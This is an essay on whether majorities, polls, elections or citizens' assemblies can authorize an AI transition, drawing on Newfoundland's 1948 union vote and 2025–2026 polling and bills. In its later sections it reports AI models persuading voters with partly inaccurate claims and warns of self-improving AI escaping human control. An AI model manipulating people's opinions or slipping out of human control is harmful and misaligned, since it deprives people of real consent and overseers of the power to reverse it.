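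People can usually accept losing a vote because they expect to win others. Suppose ten proposals each pass with 52% support, and a voter's position on one doesn't predict her position on the others. Her chance of losing all ten is 0.48^10, or about 1 in 1,500. But if the same 52% vote together every time, everyone in the other 48% loses all ten. Although they have an equal say in each vote, over time the procedure gives them no influence. Christiano regards such persistent minorities as a limit on democratic authority, because their fellow citizens can no longer claim to be treating their interests as equal.

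A vote to dissolve a country into a larger one can make all its people a permanent minority. Newfoundland elected 7 of the 262 members of Canada's House of Commons in 1949, so when its interests differed from the mainland's, Newfoundlanders who had supported union were outnumbered along with those who had opposed it. The federal government took control of sea fisheries, for example, and closed the northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stocks had collapsed. A government in St John's might well have managed the cod no better, but Newfoundlanders could have voted it out, which they could not do to a Canadian government by themselves.

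The reasons for accepting defeat are therefore weaker when the vote abolishes the body that could have reconsidered the decision. Singer's compromise is less fair to someone who risks losing every later vote at once. Waldron's argument still applies on the day of the vote, but the dissenters can no longer expect the same procedure to give them another chance. The majority needed to do more before acting on so narrow a result, though this does not mean that the dissenters' view should have prevailed. Stanley argued that rejecting the union would have let a minority overrule a majority, and would have given the winners a better reason for bitterness than the losers had.

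Requiring a supermajority is one form of protection, and Herbert wanted two thirds because only 44.5% of registered voters had voted for union. His other suggestion, that an elected parliament debate the terms before union, seems better. It would have let a majority confirm its choice after seeing the final terms, without giving a third of the voters a veto. Noel-Baker refused, and MPs passed the second reading of his bill by 217 votes to 15.

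Herbert suspected the government of fearing that the unionists would lose an election. In May 1949, less than two months after the union, Smallwood's party won 22 of the 28 seats in the new provincial legislature. Perhaps an election before the union would have gone the same way, and the delay would have done little harm. But the May result doesn't prove this, because by then voters were choosing a provincial government, and many people who had wanted Newfoundland to be a country may have seen no point in voting against the man who controlled relations with Ottawa.

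### What a majority can offer the people it has outvoted

Letting people leave is the remedy closest to consent, because someone who can refuse an arrangement and doesn't has come nearer to accepting it. But if individuals can leave only by emigrating, the whole burden of the change falls on those who opposed it. Letting whole areas leave can work better. After the Jura region of Switzerland voted in 1974 to separate from the canton of Bern, later votes allowed its southern districts to stay with Bern and communes along the new border to choose a side. This is practical when the minority is concentrated in one area, as many anti-unionists were on the Avalon. However, it would not have helped the third of Avalon voters who disagreed with their neighbours, and it can leave small territories that cannot easily support themselves.

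Compensation is more flexible. If 52 people each gain 3 units from a change and 48 each lose 2, the winners can fully compensate the losers with 96 units and keep 60. A majority that refuses such a bargain should at least explain why the losers should bear their losses. Canada gave Newfoundland transitional grants, took over a large loan, and promised to review the province's finances within eight years. But the grants went to the province as a whole, so they helped supporters and opponents alike, and money could not replace what some opponents had lost. Compensation also does not amount to consent, just as paying a patient after an unauthorized operation would not mean that she had agreed to it.

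An exemption lets the minority keep part of the old arrangement. The terms of union allowed Newfoundlanders to continue making and selling margarine, which Canadian law had long banned elsewhere. Even this small concession was useful in a poor country with few dairy cows. Exemptions work for rules that can vary by place or person, but a country cannot remain independent for only some of its citizens.

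Guaranteed rights can protect a minority's most important interests after it has lost political power. The Catholic Church had feared that union with Canada would destroy Newfoundland's church-run schools, so the terms of union protected them, and Canada's constitution gave that protection legal force. In a 1995 referendum, the provincial government asked voters to let it reduce the churches' role in schools. A 1996 speech in the Canadian House of Commons, published by openparliament.ca, gives the result as 54% in favour on a turnout of 52%. In a second referendum in 1997, 73% voted Yes, and Canada's parliament then agreed to end the churches' right to run publicly funded schools.

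The guarantee of separate schools had lasted nearly half a century, and many of the people it protected had come to want a single public system. Those who still wanted the guarantee were outvoted, as the dissenters of 1948 had been. A right that a majority can amend protects a minority only until enough people want to change it. But if nobody could have amended this one, Newfoundland's children would have stayed in separate schools for as long as anyone objected to closing them.

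## What the public has and has not been asked about advanced AI

Newfoundlanders could vote against union with Canada, but as of December 2026, no country appears to have held a national vote on whether anyone should develop superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has no procedure for a national referendum on anything. In a February 2026 column for Daily Maverick, a South African news site, Steven Boykey Sidley noted that nobody had held a referendum even on releasing existing AI systems to billions of people. He wanted a vote but admitted he had no idea what to put on the ballot.

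In November 2025 the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI. "No one," he said. "Honestly, no one." Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Ten years later, as Sidley points out, the company still answered to a private board. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

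In most countries a company doesn't need permission to train a more capable AI system, so development continues by default.

### What pollsters asked

In September 2026 the research firm Public First polled people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for the news organisation Politico. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, respondents could say either that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of the significant benefits. IRTAFAX (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country between 13 and 15 September. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain, and between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted development to continue. Even the British figure exceeds one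 half by less than the 2.2-point margin of error, although Digi24 calls the result a majority for a pause.

A few days earlier, Data for Progress, a progressive American polling firm, had published a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, and 63% of Republicans supported it. Support for a pause was at least 17 points lower in Public First's American sample. The polls used different samples and different questions, and only Public First's question is known to have set the benefits of continuing against the risks.

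Two more polls came out before the American elections of 3 November. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and defined superintelligent AI for them as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, asked about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

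### How much the answers depend on the question

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) shows how much poll results depend on the alternatives offered. The institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards for the most advanced systems beat an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and also beat no regulation. But when the only options were a temporary ban and no rules, the ban won by 63% to 17%.

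Standards beat both alternatives among these respondents, so their preferences did not form a cycle like those of the three groups in the Brexit example. But a pollster who left standards out could report that Americans want a ban. Data for Progress asked about a single proposal, so some of its 68% may have wanted standards most and backed the proposal because it seemed better than nothing. Other surveys also suggest that people prefer something milder than a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* found that people in nine European countries wanted "rules, not bans".

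Many people who hold these opinions do not give them much weight. Another September poll surveyed 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched after the AI industry opposed his failed run for Congress. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that voters of both parties wanted the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide the future of AI. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. Few people would choose to be governed by billionaires, so we learn little from the first finding about how the public should decide. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports little agreement on who should regulate AI.

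Many voters can fear AI while few treat it as a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all respondents, did not name AI.

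These people may care about AI but feel unable to control it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A voter who thinks no candidate can stop AI has good reason to vote on the price of food. How the question is asked also affects where AI ranks. When Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, just over a third included AI development, putting it ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026).

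Because people give the issue low priority, the percentages are still a less reliable guide to how they would vote. Most respondents have never heard a campaign against a pause, and a real proposal would have terms, such as how long it would last and what would happen if China did not join. British support for rejoining the EU fell by 18 points when YouGov mentioned the euro and passport-free travel. Support for a pause could fall similarly, though a campaign might also raise it.

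### Why a poll cannot authorize anything

Respondents to a poll on AI answer a hypothetical question, knowing that nothing will happen to them as a result, so their answers do not amount to consent. Most citizens have not taken part in such a poll. If 68% of a hospital's patients told a researcher that they would accept a certain operation, the surgeon still could not operate on any of them without asking, let alone on the other 32%.

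A poll is not a mandate either, because voters cannot remove a pollster for asking a misleading question the way they can remove a representative for breaking a promise.

Polls are more useful as evidence that people have not agreed than as evidence that they have, because people can withhold consent without any official procedure. If a company claimed that Americans had accepted superintelligence, the finding that 58% oppose building it would be a good reason to doubt the claim.

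### Two bills and a voluntary accord

In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban the development of superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban. Miotti runs ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti calls the bill the first of its kind in the world and says that more than 70 parliamentarians have asked the prime minister to adopt it. Their request matters because bills that ministers do not support rarely become law.

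Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, five days earlier. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would punish violations of the ban with up to 20 years in prison.

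*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Sanders as saying that the people of America and the world "must determine that future". But the bill would leave the decision to Congress and a new agency. This is an ordinary way to make law, and it would be enough to authorize a ban. It would not give people in other countries a say, though, and a later Congress could repeal the ban.

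The polls also do not show support for this particular ban, because the bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than the pollster did. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some people would say existing systems already do. Bryson Gillette described superintelligence as "smarter than humans at nearly everything". Someone could oppose that and still want to keep much of what the bill might prohibit, just as people who agreed on "Leave" in 2016 pictured different things.

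President Trump instead signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An elected president is entitled to sign such a document, but it adds little authority to what the companies do, since they were already free to develop AI and remain free to ignore the accord. Trump can hardly claim that the public has endorsed his approach either, since 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI.

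### The American elections of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and some of them soon treated the result as an instruction about AI. Sanders called on the new majority to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Casar described the result as an "early tremor" of a political earthquake over AI.

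Some evidence supports this reading. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned against data centres, the large computing facilities that companies use to train and run AI. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-industry political groups struggled to turn their money into victories.

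Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 AI "boosters" among the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published. Republicans in Congress lean towards supporting data centres on average, so this count would suggest that voters were punishing boosters only if boosters were clearly less common among the Republicans who kept their seats.

The exit polls suggest a different main cause. CBS News (2026) concludes that the election was "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", with inflation and the economy driving many votes. As in East Germany in 1990, voters chose between whole programmes. The largest AI-funded groups on both sides also stayed out of most general-election contests, so few voters had to choose between two candidates who differed mainly on AI. The result may well authorize Congress to regulate the industry, since any elected majority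 can do that, but it isn't evidence that voters chose a ban on superintelligence.

Voters came closest to deciding something about AI directly in 41 local votes on data centres held the same day. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they chose the restrictive side in 40 of them, approving 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeating 13 that favoured them. Nine of these 40 measures were non-binding. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues), which counts the measures differently, puts the total at 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restriction. More than 100 million Americans have voted in each recent midterm election,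 so only a tiny share of the electorate took part.

These votes were clear and mostly binding, but they were about where to put data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists electricity demand, size, community input and tax incentives among voters' concerns, and notes that several measures apply only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts. The votes don't show what people think of superintelligence. A resident who hopes it arrives soon might vote for a ban because she dislikes noise and high electricity bills, while a neighbour who fears it might vote against the ban because he wants the tax revenue. A company that loses in one town can also try another, and according to the *Review*, existing data centres are likely to become more valuable as new ones become harder to build.

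### What "strong public buy-in" would require

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a short Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The signatories range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

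The statement sets two separate conditions, so scientists could not lift the prohibition by themselves, even if they all agreed that superintelligence was safe. Being right about safety would not give them the authority to proceed. The statement would also reverse the current default, under which development continues unless somebody stops it. Development would instead stop until the public agreed, and silence would count as a refusal.

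But the statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". It could mean a poll, an election, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and "strong" might mean anything from a bare majority to two thirds. The statement also doesn't specify which public must agree. Superintelligence would affect both Americans and Indians, but it is unclear whether the condition would be met if 70% of Americans approved and 60% of Indians objected. This vagueness makes little difference for now, because the condition is unmet on any of these readings. In its own survey that month, Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. The vagueness would matter if opinion became more favourable, because each side would then have a reason to pick the definition that suited it.

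### Whether using AI amounts to consent

Someone might argue that votes are beside the point because people have already chosen AI by using it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, many pay for them, and their money funds the next generation of systems. Sidley describes and rejects a version of this view, in which companies build products, customers decide whether they are worth the price, and governments step in when the products are dangerous.

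Use deserves some weight as evidence. Complaining about AI to a pollster is easy, and someone who complains but pays for a monthly subscription presumably finds the product useful. But many users have doubts about where the technology is going. Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* (2026) covers a survey in which the share of respondents who used platforms such as ChatGPT rose from 48% in December 2025 to 56% in March 2026, when 57% said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The two March figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents belonged to both groups, and at least 23% of users thought the risks were greater. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative.

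These users are not necessarily hypocrites. If one of them cancels her subscription, she loses a useful tool and development continues as before. Similarly, a commuter can vote for fewer cars in the city and still drive to work, because leaving her own car at home would make her late without clearing the road.

The argument looks even weaker under Simmons's conditions for silent consent, which include knowing that one is agreeing and having an easy way to object. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a job application has no reason to think she is agreeing to superintelligence, and she may be using it because her employer told her to. Above all, refusing to use AI doesn't exempt anyone from its effects. If an AI transition comes, the 44% of respondents who did not use these platforms in March will live through it too.

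A person who uses an AI product agrees to that product's terms. She has not agreed to the more advanced systems that the company might later build with the money she paid, and she certainly has not agreed to them on anyone else's behalf.

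## Could a vote or a citizens' assembly authorize the AI transition?

A procedure designed to authorize an AI transition might give someone the right to bring one about, though polls and AI subscriptions don't. Most recent proposals rely on citizens' assemblies, because people chosen by lot can study a subject for months before they decide. The proposals differ widely on who would have to follow an assembly's decisions.

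### Who would decide, and who would have to obey

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare them. Its six "Democracy Levels" grade how much power an authority that could otherwise decide alone, such as an AI company or a government, has handed to a public process. The levels imitate those that engineers use to grade self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process does | What the company or government can still do |
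|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Decide everything |
| 1 | Gives advice on a question the authority picks | Reinterpret or ignore the advice |
| 2 | Writes a decision that is ready to carry out | Amend or veto it under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Refuse only what is infeasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and then binds | Set the condition in advance |
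| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen | Nothing on its own within that field |

An authority can choose a different level for each kind of decision. Normally a lottery would pick the assembly's members and a separate organisation would run the meetings. Ovadya and his co-authors don't assume the highest level is always best, because a binding decision by badly informed or unrepresentative members can do more harm than bad advice.

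They place Anthropic's 2023 experiment at about level 1. Roughly 1,000 Americans proposed and judged principles for an AI model to follow. Anthropic trained a research model on the principles and later used one of them in a model it released. The company chose the subject and decided what to do with the answers.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving the public more power over the same kind of document, which AI companies call a model's constitution. On his People's AI Constitution Council, 100 randomly selected Americans would serve two-year terms. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures. The federal government would then buy models only from companies that had trained them on one of the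 three. The Council's choice would bind the government as a buyer but put only commercial pressure on companies, which could refuse and lose the contracts.

The Council would influence how AI models behave but would have no say in whether anyone may build more powerful ones. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would help write the training material, assess the candidates and call the members back when capabilities change. That would give officials a lot of influence over what the 100 members know.

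Hélène Landemore, who argues that decisions benefit from including many people who think differently, wants the whole world to take part in deciding how AI is governed. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she proposes three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. Second, smaller groups would discuss and improve the draft online. Third, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

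No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break daily, though doing so harms their reputation somewhat. She also thinks that a country or company that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to chips.

In the first stage, users would in effect select themselves, and the companies would run the consultation. Landemore admits that the resulting draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the correction often took a century or more, and she wants to start with chatbots because she thinks the world may not have even a few years.

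In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, call for a citizens' assembly to address the pace of AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They don't expect it to work by coercion. They think companies and governments are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter gives up on it only when she stops trusting the others.

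Suppose there are six AI companies. A joint slowdown is worth 10 to each, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while another company races is worth nothing. A company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all five others will. If it gives each of them an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%, so a modest increase in trust can stop the race. Landemore and Tang argue that outside evaluators can't supply this trust on their own while companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the parties also need a witness they all believe.

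The argument depends on every company preferring the shared slowdown. If winning the race alone were worth 12, more than the shared slowdown, a company certain that its rivals would hold back would have even more reason to race. A global assembly might also persuade Washington and Beijing that each was keeping its word, but that would not give the assembly any right to decide for the people of either country.

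*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* defends a smaller role. An assembly is well suited to setting out what a society values and how much risk it will accept. It is too slow and knows too little to diagnose a malfunctioning AI system or manage an emergency. But it could set binding limits on emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether officials had followed them. This is the most convincing division of labour proposed so far, because it gives members questions of value without assuming they can do an engineer's job.

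Taiwan has already held an assembly on one problem caused by AI. In 2024 its government texted 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated fakes. Tang explains that 447 people, chosen to match the population, then discussed the answers in groups of ten. A proposal could go forward only if everyone at a table could live with it, a standard Tang calls "consent, if not consensus". This protects dissenters at the table, but the other 23 million Taiwanese never had the chance to object, so it does not supply their consent.

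### The case for letting people decide

A decision can have authority even when nobody can foresee its outcome. Parliaments declare wars whose course nobody can predict, and Estonians joined an EU that later created a rescue fund no one had planned. If unforeseeable outcomes deprived decisions of authority, hardly any important decision would have had it. Waldron argues for respecting majority decisions because an equal vote treats people as equals when they disagree, and this reason applies just as well when nobody knows what will happen.

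Things will change even if the public refuses to decide. A surgeon can leave his patient alone until she agrees to the operation, but companies will continue building more capable AI systems while the public waits to understand the transition.

Without a public procedure, the heads of a few companies and two governments will probably decide. Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly* quotes Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, as saying that he "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries". The companies know more than others about the technology, but little more than anyone else about how people will live after an AI transition, and they stand to profit from it.

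Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative American site, makes the opposite case. It claims that fear usually outweighs everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would stop advancing, and that the free market already acts as a democratic check on people like Elon Musk. The market responds to customers, but it gives more influence to those who spend more and none to people who are affected but buy nothing.

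Voters don't simply reject new technology, either. In 1998 two thirds of Swiss voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering, including a ban on genetically modified animals, but in 2005 a majority approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. They seem to have judged some uses worth the risk and others not.

This is a good case for holding votes on AI and for treating many of the resulting decisions as authoritative. Whether it applies to an entire AI transition depends on four further difficulties.

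### A whole transition or one step

A vote on "the AI transition" would have no definite subject, because the phrase could mean AI that does most office work, AI that runs ministries, or superintelligence that nobody can control. A Yes would be less informative than the Leave vote in the 2016 Brexit referendum, because voters then could at least look up what Norway or Canada had agreed with the EU.

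The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced a much clearer question in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments that combined DNA from different species. Some scientists warned that the experiments could create dangerous new organisms. As Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts, the city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. The board heard evidence for months and recommended that the work go ahead with safeguards. The city council turned the recommendations into law in February 1977.

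The board members had to judge one type of experiment in one city, and they could ask what equipment would contain it. They didn't have to predict the future of biotechnology, which they could do no better than anyone else. Observer credits the clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge. The rules may have helped, but it must also have mattered that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already there.

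A similar question about AI would name an act, such as letting AI systems design and train their successors without a person approving each stage. Voters could understand what they were allowing and what would remain forbidden, even though they could not foresee all the consequences.

Breaking a transition into steps creates a different problem, because people can approve every step without ever approving the total. Suppose voters will accept a 5% chance of disaster but no more. They face ten proposals over ten years, each with a 3% chance, and approve them all. The chance of at least one disaster is then

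1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

Together the decisions exceeded the limit five times over, although each was within it. Before approving the next step, voters would need an honest calculation of how much risk they had already accepted, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate that for AI.

### People abroad and people not yet born

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle explains what was wrong with excluding most EU citizens from the Brexit vote. It is also an objection to any national vote on superintelligence, which could change or end the lives of people in every country.

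Taken as a general rule, the principle includes too many people. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who each want to marry the same woman. Her choice affects all of them deeply, but none of them should have a vote on it. The principle is also circular, as Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, because who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who gets to decide. Including everyone who might be affected by any possible decision avoids this problem, but it would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

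A narrower principle gives a say only to those who have to obey the decision. This works well for tax law, but it would exclude Kenyans from an American decision to allow superintelligence, even though a system that escaped human control in California could harm them as much as it harmed Americans.

A global assembly would include them. If its 1,000 members matched the world's population, about 175 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. A first Global Assembly met alongside the 2021 UN climate summit, according to Democracy Without Borders, and *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes the creation of a permanent one, with climate as its first subject. But an American government would be unlikely to obey a body with 40 Americans in it, and members from dictatorships might not dare to contradict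 their rulers.

People not yet born cannot take part in an assembly. A country can appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done since 2016 with a commissioner who reviews public bodies' plans but cannot veto them, but that person cannot consult them. Two spokespeople could disagree about whether future people would want every precaution against extinction or cures as soon as possible, and no constituent would ever correct either of them. The decision about AI also influences who will be born and whether anyone will be born at all.

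Defenders of national votes can answer that every electorate makes decisions that affect outsiders. When Sweden held its referendum on nuclear power in 1980, it had two reactors at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, and Danes had no vote. The result still had authority within Sweden, but Denmark had a legitimate complaint. Sweden eventually closed both reactors, partly because of Danish pressure.

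The Swedish comparison supports the conclusion that voters in one country can authorize their government to permit or forbid something at home, but can't waive the complaints of people elsewhere whom they expose to a serious new danger. With superintelligence, those people could be the rest of the world. Even after a national Yes vote, a government would therefore still be obliged to negotiate with other countries before it acted.

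### Approval that the change itself produces

People who can't foresee an AI transition might ratify it after they have lived with it. Ireland's 1937 constitution acquired much of its authority this way. But by the time people vote, AI systems may have influenced what they think of the transition.

There is good evidence that AI systems can change political opinions. In three experiments reported in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those whom a model had tried to persuade with a control group. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the model moved opinion by about 16 points on average. Nearly a third of its factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. A month after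 participants talked to one ordinary model, about two fifths of the initial effect remained.

These experiments don't show that a company could win a referendum, because outside an experiment people can close the conversation and opponents can use AI systems too. But *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman 2026) describes how political groups have already begun to use AI systems to draft ballot proposals, gather signatures and persuade voters. After an AI transition, AI systems might also write most of the news and teach most of the children.

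Later approval is useful as evidence only if people would have been less likely to give it to a bad change than to a good one. Suppose an observer is 50% confident that a transition was good for people. If they would approve a good one with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3, their approval raises her confidence to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

If persuasive AI systems make people 85% likely to approve a bad transition, the same approval raises her confidence that the transition is good to only 51%, and even a unanimous vote would give her almost no evidence.

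A government or company also can't justify a transition by pointing to contaminated approval, because the transition was bound to produce that approval. Suppose a surgeon implants a device in a patient without asking her, and the device makes her grateful for it. Her gratitude is sincere, but it can't make the operation permissible, because the surgeon would have received it whatever else the device did to her.

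It would be absurd to dismiss people's judgment of a change just because the change shaped them, since every large change does that. Irish schools taught children under the new constitution, and younger East Germans grew up in a united country. A more sensible test is whether people could realistically have come to reject the change. After reunification, East Germans had opposition parties, a free press and relatives who complained.

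A vote to ratify an AI transition would need similar protection. Opponents would need channels to voters that the companies and their systems did not control. Setting the standards beforehand would also help, because people in 2040 could then judge the results by what people in 2030 had asked for as well as by their own tastes. Citizens' assemblies can have the same problem, since two of Landemore's three stages use AI models to collect, summarise or moderate what people say. The Carnegie Endowment, in a May 2026 analysis, doubts that democratic institutions can yet govern AI-assisted deliberation.

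### Giving up the power to reverse

People delegate important decisions all the time without losing the right to take them back. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and can change the law if the results are bad. There is no obvious reason voters couldn't authorize an AI system to run a country's electricity grid on the same terms.

An AI transition could go further, to the point where nobody can take the power back. Meta's Alexandr Wang has warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams. People could also lose control gradually, without any change in the law. If a tax office gives its work to AI systems and stops replacing staff, and 5% of the remaining staff leave each year, about 36% will be left after 20 years. Parliament could still order the systems switched off, but it might not dare to, because too few people would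 know how to collect the taxes.

John Stuart Mill's argument against voluntary slavery in *On Liberty* (1859) is a reason to doubt that anyone can authorize the AI transition. Mill held that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery. The principle of freedom, he wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free", because we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice would give up all his later ones.

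Mill's argument applies to permanently giving up the power to choose. It doesn't rule out every choice that can't be undone. People validly have children and donate kidneys, and a kidney donor can still run the rest of her life. The argument is stronger for a society than for one person, because the majority would also be giving up the power of the people it outvoted and of everyone born later.

East Germany's parliament abolished itself, but its voters gained seats in another parliament of people like themselves, and those who lost one election could win a later one. If people permanently transferred control to AI systems, they could not vote to take it back, however well the systems governed.

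A majority can authorize a great deal of delegation to AI, so long as people keep a practical way to end it, but probably not a transfer that is meant to be permanent or that officials know will be. Superintelligence might govern so much better than people that it would be wrong to keep the option of removing it. Even then, being right wouldn't give it authority, as Estlund argues about experts, and people who could remove such good systems would presumably have little reason to.

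### Whether pausing and proceeding need equal authority

A vote to pause AI development usually leaves a later vote possible, while a vote to proceed may not. This seems to place the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, although delay also harms some people permanently. For example, a patient with two years to live can't benefit from a treatment that a five-year pause has postponed.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a third of these deaths, and that a pause delays this by five years. The pause then costs 100 million lives. Now suppose that it also reduces the chance of a disaster that kills everyone. With 8.3 billion people alive, it saves more lives than it costs if it reduces that chance by more than

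100 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 1.2 percentage points

Each of these figures is open to dispute. AI might prevent far fewer deaths, and a pause might not reduce the risk at all if researchers didn't use the time well. The calculation also excludes people not yet born. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that if all possible future lives count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He noted that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has much more reason to hurry.

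A government needs more authority to allow superintelligence than to pause its development, because voters can later end a pause, while superintelligence may endanger people who never agreed to it and can't escape it. Similarly, most people accept that a doctor needs clearer permission to try a risky treatment than to wait, even though waiting can be fatal. A pause still withholds a possible benefit for a time, and the possibility of a later vote doesn't settle which choice is better.

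The difference between a pause and a ban shrinks if the pause is easy to renew without a vote. A series of short pauses can become a ban that nobody chose, and the engineers and companies may leave in the meantime, as happened with nuclear power. A pause with a fixed end, like the Swiss moratorium of 1990, avoids this because its supporters must win another vote to extend it.

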